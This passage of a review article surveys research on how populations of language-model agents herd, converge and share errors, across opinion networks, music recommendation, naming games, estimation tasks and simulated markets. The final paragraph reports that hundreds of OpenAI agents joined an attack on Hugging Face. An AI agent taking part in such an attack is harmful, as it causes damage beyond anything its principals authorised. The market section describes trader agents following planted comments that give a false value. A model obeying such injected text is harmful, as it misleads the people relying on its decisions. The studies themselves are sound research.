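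Friendly neighbours had weights between 0.99 and 3.03, depending on the model and the type of question. Unfriendly neighbours clearly repelled agents in only one of eight cases, GPT-4o mini on political statements. In most of the other cases, they still attracted agents, though more weakly than friendly neighbours did. A developer who tells agents to distrust one another therefore can't assume they will act as contrarians.

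El and colleagues tested the model on questions that they had not used to fit it. Their score gives equal weight to agents that switch opinions and agents that don't, so a rule that always repeats an agent's last opinion scores 50% for the next round. The fitted model scored 75% to 86% for the next round, but only 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. Over all eight rounds, it was sometimes hardly better than a simpler rule in which every agent responds to the population's average opinion. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, in networks left out of the fitting, the fitted model scored 60.8% and the simpler rule scored 60.5%.

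The method also worked in a mixed community of 32 GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 32 DeepSeek V4 Flash agents, scoring about 80% on next-round predictions. For GPT-4o mini, a model fitted on random networks predicted the next round well in other kinds of network, such as square grids.

El and colleagues then varied the randomness of the choices in their fitted model to find its critical point. For every language model and type of question, the randomness estimated from the real agents was below the critical level, so the theory predicts order. Consistent with this, the agents began with weak opinions and formed stronger ones over the eight rounds. But the team did not make real agents more random or more diverse until order disappeared, so the study does not show how much variety among personas would prevent alignment.

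### Popular songs in parallel worlds

Many agents will see only a total, such as the number of times others have recommended a product, not individual opinions. They then influence one another through a shared state. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download.

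The team used 48 new AI-generated songs, which the agents knew only by their titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend. Then the next agent took its turn. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate worlds:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw nothing of what others had recommended.
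- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had, with the titles in random order.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents each saw the same kind of totals, with the most recommended songs at the top.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The independent world is the control, which shows how appealing each song is without social influence.

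Hashemi and colleagues measured the difference from independent judgement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where p_i is song i's share of recommendations in a world with influence and q_i its share in the independent world. Averaged over the models, D was about nine times as large as in the original human data under weak influence and about four times as large under strong influence.

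These ratios are larger than the underlying changes in popularity, because D grows roughly as the square of a small change. Suppose two songs are equally popular in the independent world. If influence shifts their shares to 60% and 40%, D is 0.020. If it shifts them to 80% and 20%, D is 0.193. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but D is almost ten times as large. The average difference in a song's share between parallel worlds does not grow this way. By that measure, models without a reasoning mode were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people.

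The two ratios also imply that people's divergence more than doubled when popular songs moved to the top of the list. People strongly favoured songs near the top even without social information, whereas most of the language models did not.

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures are only a rough benchmark. People listened to different songs from those given to the agents, chose how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. With weak influence, they also saw the songs in a grid rather than a list. Letting the agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced both divergence and unpredictability.

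People corrected early mistakes more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with influence, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. In the language-model worlds, the match improved in some and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The models might have corrected their mistakes in a longer experiment.

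More capable models were less susceptible. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85, and GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, which was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

This seems to contradict both studies of the majority force, in which more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely. But the prompts in those experiments contained little besides the opinions of others, so a model that used the prompt well would follow them. The music agents also had lyrics to judge and a taste to apply, and a capable model may give these more weight. No one has tested this explanation by adding such information to the same task step by step. If the explanation is right, β measured in one task is a poor predictor of how strongly the same model will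 follow others in a different task.

### When following others has a price

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, by contrast, found in 2025 that language models herded less than finance professionals. They used trading experiments that economists had earlier run with people, and the models relied mostly on their own information.

In such an experiment, each trader receives a private but unreliable clue to an asset's value and sees the earlier trades and the current price. Herding means trading against one's own clue to follow other traders. When many traders buy, the price rises, so joining them becomes more expensive. A music agent faces no such price increase when it recommends a popular song. Each trader also receives a clue regardless of what others do, whereas popularity affects which lyrics a music agent reads. The two results are therefore compatible, and we can't infer from either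 how language models behave in general.

The strength of influence may also change with conditions. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse a theoretical population in which agents defer to one another more under stress. The agents then behave as if they shared a source of risk, even without a common shock. The numbers are illustrative, so the analysis shows only that this could happen. If it does, influence measured in calm conditions might understate influence in a crisis.

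### Which option wins

Predicting that a population will align is easier than predicting which option it will choose. Without a bias, chance alone decides between the options.

If the agents are biased toward one option, the chance that they settle on it depends on the size of the group. Suppose β is 2 and each agent would choose A 55% of the time in an evenly split group. Starting from an even split, a population of 20 would settle on A in about two-thirds of runs, a population of 200 in about 92%, and a population of 2,000 in almost all. Early chance fluctuations shrink as 1/√N, so a slight bias reliably determines the outcome only in a large group. These figures assume that the bias stays the same as the group grows, but De Marzo and colleagues found that it often shrinks. In that case, larger groups follow the preference more reliably only if the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

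Experiments with a different task also show a change from chance to preference. In *Indirect tipping*, which builds on their earlier study of group size (PNAS, August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had random pairs of agents try to choose the same word, using a memory of their recent encounters. The result depends heavily on chance in small populations, but collective preferences for particular words increasingly decide it in large ones. These preferences can differ from those of agents tested alone, because interaction can strengthen, weaken or reverse an individual bias. Testing single agents or a small group may therefore lead to a wrong prediction of which word a large population will choose.

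Flint and colleagues also measured what share of a population must be committed agents, who always use the same word, to overturn an established one. A population with many options has no single tipping point, because this share depends on the population's size and on which word replaces which. As populations grow, the share rises for some pairs of words and falls for others, then levels off. In a large population of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could move everyone from one emotion word to another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible through a third word.

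El and colleagues ran each set-up four times, with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. One run might keep its initial majority while another lost it. The fitted model reproduced how common each kind of outcome was, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for political statements, but this does not make it possible to predict how a particular run will end. Wrong majorities on mathematics questions became correct more often than correct ones became wrong, and in three of the four language models, opinions on political statements tended to drift to the political right.

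In the music experiment, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and all 13 under strong influence.

An urn of coloured balls shows why early choices can matter so much when totals accumulate. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the rule can predict that the share will settle, but has to watch the first draws to estimate where.

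## Copies of a model given the same information

A few early choices can influence a population only if later members might otherwise have chosen differently. Copies of one model often make the same choice even without seeing one another's choices.

### Agreement without contact

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. Each model answered every question 50 times, without access to its earlier answers. Two copies of one model agreed 58% of the time on average, compared with 37% for two different models and 14% for two people.

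Such an agreement rate indicates how much of a population would act alike. If two copies agree with probability A, the share of copies giving the most common answer is between A and √A. For A = 58%, that is 58% to 76%. If all the copies answered at once, that would already be lockstep, even though the coupling strength K is zero.

In two further conditions, the team promised a reward for matching another agent's answer or for differing from it. Copies of a model agreed 72% of the time when the reward was for matching and 27% when it was for differing, compared with 31% and 4% for people. Results varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 57% agreement without a reward to 14% when the reward was for differing, while Gemma 3 27B stayed at 92% to 93%.

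Two copies with the same prompt have no basis for taking different roles, because both have the same information. They can differ only by chance, and language models are poor at choosing at random. Writing out a long list of valid answers before picking one helped. Telling them that they faced an identical copy made little difference on average.

### Errors in the same direction

Copies also make the same mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Many answers were wrong by a factor of more than 100, so they measured errors in powers of ten.

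In repeated answers to any one question, copies given exactly the same input varied independently, with correlations close to zero. But across questions their errors correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for different models, because on each question all the copies missed by a similar amount in the same direction. By the variance formula, a correlation of 0.91 makes 30 copies equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Averaging 30 copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. It would have fallen by at least 74% if the answers had been both independent and unbiased on every question.

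All 15 models' estimates were skewed towards about a million, so they were too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. This bias explains only about 17% of the error the models share. The rest could come from similar training text or from the questions themselves.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let teams of five copies see one another's answers and revise their own twice. The spread within a team shrank by 93%, but the common error hardly changed. In a second set of runs, they compared this with agents that revised alone. The spread fell from 0.22 to 0.05 powers of ten when agents saw their teammates' answers and rose to 0.43 when they did not, so the convergence came from mutual influence. The small gain in accuracy came from revising, since agents that worked alone improved at least as much. (A software fault showed some agents a wrong number, but leaving out the affected teams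 did not change these results.)

Three studies of other tasks measured how much different models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts of 568 events, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) covers estimates of how strongly factors affect an outcome, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers questions about images.

| Task | Models | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
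| Rough numerical estimates | 15 small open models | 0.59 |
| Forecasts of events | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Strength of effects | Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Questions about images | 17 models from 8 families | 0.67 within a family, 0.53 between families |

Forecasting errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are independent. Suppose three people forecast events as unpredictable as coin tosses, and their forecasts scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), their errors correlate at 0.96, because nearly all of each error comes from the shared outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts its average correlation of 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work and may involve events that were easier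 or harder to predict. Differences in question difficulty similarly raise the correlations for images, because most models get the hard ones wrong.

The very high correlations for effect strength are based on only 34 estimates. They also partly reflect one shared discrepancy between a factor's overall association with the outcome and its effect when other factors stay fixed. Removing this discrepancy lowered the correlations on the real data sets, but not in a randomized test.

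Buying models from different companies may not give much protection. Models from the same family were more alike on questions about images than models from different families, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no distinguishable difference of this kind for numerical estimates.

### Making copies differ

Raising the temperature lowered agreement in the naming experiment, though copies still agreed more than people did. In the estimation experiment, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers in the four models tested, but the answers stayed centered on the same wrong value, so the error of a team of ten changed by at most about 1%.

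Independent randomness therefore helps when identical actions are the danger, such as every client contacting a server at the same moment. It helps much less when the total number of agents that take an action matters. If each of 10,000 trading agents independently has a 70% chance of selling after a certain headline, the number that sell will nearly always be within about 100 of 7,000.

Copies can also share their randomness. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that when one model's answers were drawn independently, the answers to particular questions had no detectable tendency to be right or wrong together. The tendency appeared when all the questions in one pass through a test shared a random seed (the number that starts the random draws) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

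Personas change what each agent reads, so they can shift its tendencies instead of only adding noise. Hashemi and colleagues used personas for this reason and cite earlier work in which personas made responses more diverse in a repeatable way. Personas modelled on the human participants also lowered agreement in the naming experiment. But *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes "persona collapse", in which agents end up behaving alike despite having personas that should make them behave differently. A developer therefore can't estimate diversity by counting personas.

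Fortuna and Bertalanič also gave each of five agents a different outline for solving the problem. This reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompts they had tested. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no combination was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. They tested only small models without extended reasoning, so larger models might respond differently.

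### Similar traders in a simulated market

In a market, a shared error can move the price that everyone sees. Ross and colleagues first measured how alike trading models are outside a market. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and fitted a straight line relating its order to the gap. They then correlated the models' residuals, the parts of their orders that the lines did not explain.

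This remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half that of a single model. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, as measured by either scores on the MMLU-Pro test or users' ratings. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

The evidence on capability is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values of 0.001 or less are probably too low, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. GPT-5.4 nano also ranks near the bottom of the researchers' list on one of the two measures of capability and near the top on the other. If weaker models answer more erratically, that alone would lower their correlations. The claim has some outside support,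 since Fortuna and Bertalanič cite two studies from 2025 in which more capable models made more similar errors.

The remainder is also not purely error, because all the models read the same analysts' views and a sensible response to those views would count towards the correlation. Averaging five answers also removes much of each model's randomness, so two individual agents would be less alike than these figures suggest. More capable models were less influenced by popularity in the music experiment, so capability may affect coupling as well. Greater capability could therefore make agents both more alike and less responsive to one another.

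Ross and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single share. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders placed random orders, and the others were all copies of one language model, which received the price and a noisy signal of the true value. The team tested three models, with five runs for each setting.

The price stayed closer to the true value on average as the proportion of language-model traders increased. When a share was priced below its true value, the models bought it, which raised the price and reduced the reason to buy. Here feedback through the price stabilized the market, and having similar traders strengthened that effect. When all the traders were language models, the remaining pricing error was about $1.30 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed the largest orders for a given gap between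 price and true value, and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which placed the smallest.

In the next experiment, every language-model trader received eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. The error now grew with the share of language-model traders. When all the traders were language models, it reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments only 68% of orders did so for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

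Traders who accept such comments will push a $100 share down to between $70 and $80 and keep it there. The experiment therefore mainly shows that these models often follow a confident instruction about value, and that adding more of them does not reduce the error. Ordinary news seldom includes a specific number for traders to use. The team ran each setting only three times. It also did not give different traders different false comments, so it could not separate the effect of being misled from the effect of everyone being misled in the same way.

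Another common cause was that all the language-model traders started with the same cash and the same number of shares. They therefore reached their limits at similar times whichever model they ran on, just as solar inverters with the same switch-off frequency disconnect together. Ross and colleagues consider this the main source of correlation between different model families in their market. Varying the starting amounts would reduce this correlation without changing the models.

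### When all agents become more deferential

According to Nagaraj and Lee, agents can move together even if they run on different models and nothing pushes their own judgements in the same direction. They suppose that each agent's harmful activity, L, has two parts. One is a private tendency that varies independently between agents and has an average of μ. The other is a fraction λ of the others' average activity. Averaging over all N agents gives

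$$\bar L=\mu_N+\lambda\bar L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar L=\frac{\mu_N}{1-\lambda}$$

where μ_N is the average private tendency among those N agents. In a large population, μ_N is very close to μ. The factor 1/(1 − λ) has the same form as the one for imitation in the threshold model.

If λ never changes, interaction makes the population more active but not more variable, because the private differences average out. If λ instead rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.6 under stress, average activity doubles from 1.25μ to 2.5μ as soon as stress begins. Adding agents or using a different model for each one does not smooth out this change.

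The argument still requires the agents to have two things in common. The first is stress, a shared signal that reaches every agent at once, although it changes how much they defer to one another and not which action they favor. The second is that their private tendencies must lean the same way on average. If half of them lean towards buying and half equally strongly towards selling, μ is zero, and greater deference does not change the average. The model also has no threshold as long as λ stays below 1, so activity jumps only if λ jumps.

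Dividing the agents into groups that do not interact would help if each group faced stress at a different time, but Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that market-wide disorder would reach all the groups at once.

They also call the central assumption, that deference rises under stress, a conjecture. To test it, they suggest repeating the trading experiments of Hansen and Lee with less time to decide or less reliable clues. In the original experiments, language models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time. Models instructed to maximize profit followed the crowd somewhat more often. Deference therefore depends partly on the prompt, so a stress test would have to keep the instructions fixed.

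### The order of a news feed

Agents can also respond in the same way to how information is presented. Hansen and Lee reversed the colours in their experiment, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, but left the stated probabilities unchanged. About a quarter of the models' decisions became outright errors.

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, describe a similar effect of position. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and decided which to endorse. The program shuffled the items for each visit and either hid the number of earlier endorsements, showed the real number or showed an invented one. Agents chose almost exclusively from the first few items, even when items far down the list appeared very popular. Among the first few, an item with any endorsements was more likely to receive another, but additional endorsements had no systematic effect.

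Because the program shuffled the feed, each agent saw different items at the top, so their preference for top items could not align their choices. On a platform that shows everyone the same order, that preference would lead most agents to the same few items even if they did not influence one another. If the platform also ranked items by popularity, the agents' choices would affect the order and create feedback through a shared state. An experimenter could separate these cases by keeping the likes and changing only who sees which order.

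The finding comes from an unpublished manuscript and may not apply to other tasks, because most models in the music experiment did not favour the top of the list without popularity counts.

### Agents outside the laboratory

Even in simulations, it can be hard to tell why agents act together. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that agents in simulated economies, markets and social networks tended to raise or lower the risk of an extreme event at the same time. But the agents influenced one another and also responded to a common environment, and the researchers did not separate these causes.

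Deployed agents are even harder to study because nobody controls what they read. The largest public example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses more than 4 million Moltbook posts from about 185,000 active agents and reports many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities. It also mentions doubts about how well the site verifies that its users are agents and how much humans take part.

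Two other studies of Moltbook reach conclusions that seem to conflict. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), the average content of posts soon stabilized, but individual agents remained diverse, adapted little to those they interacted with and reached no consensus. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found them more responsive. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, drifted away from their stated personas and converged on the norms of each community. Hostile early posts also led to more conflict in the replies.

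Both descriptions can be true, because an agent may adopt a community's style or respond to upvotes without taking up the opinions of the agents it talks to. Neither supports the idea that connecting many agents is enough to make them move in lockstep. The convergence on norms is also weak evidence of mutual influence, since agents in one community may run on the same model or read the same rules. To test for mutual influence, researchers would need to compare these agents with similar ones that receive the same rules but can't see other members' posts.

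METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on the company Hugging Face. That share alone is not evidence for or against a threshold, because a common task, influence among the agents, or both could have produced it. To use the case as evidence, someone would have to measure the coupling and diversity of such agents.
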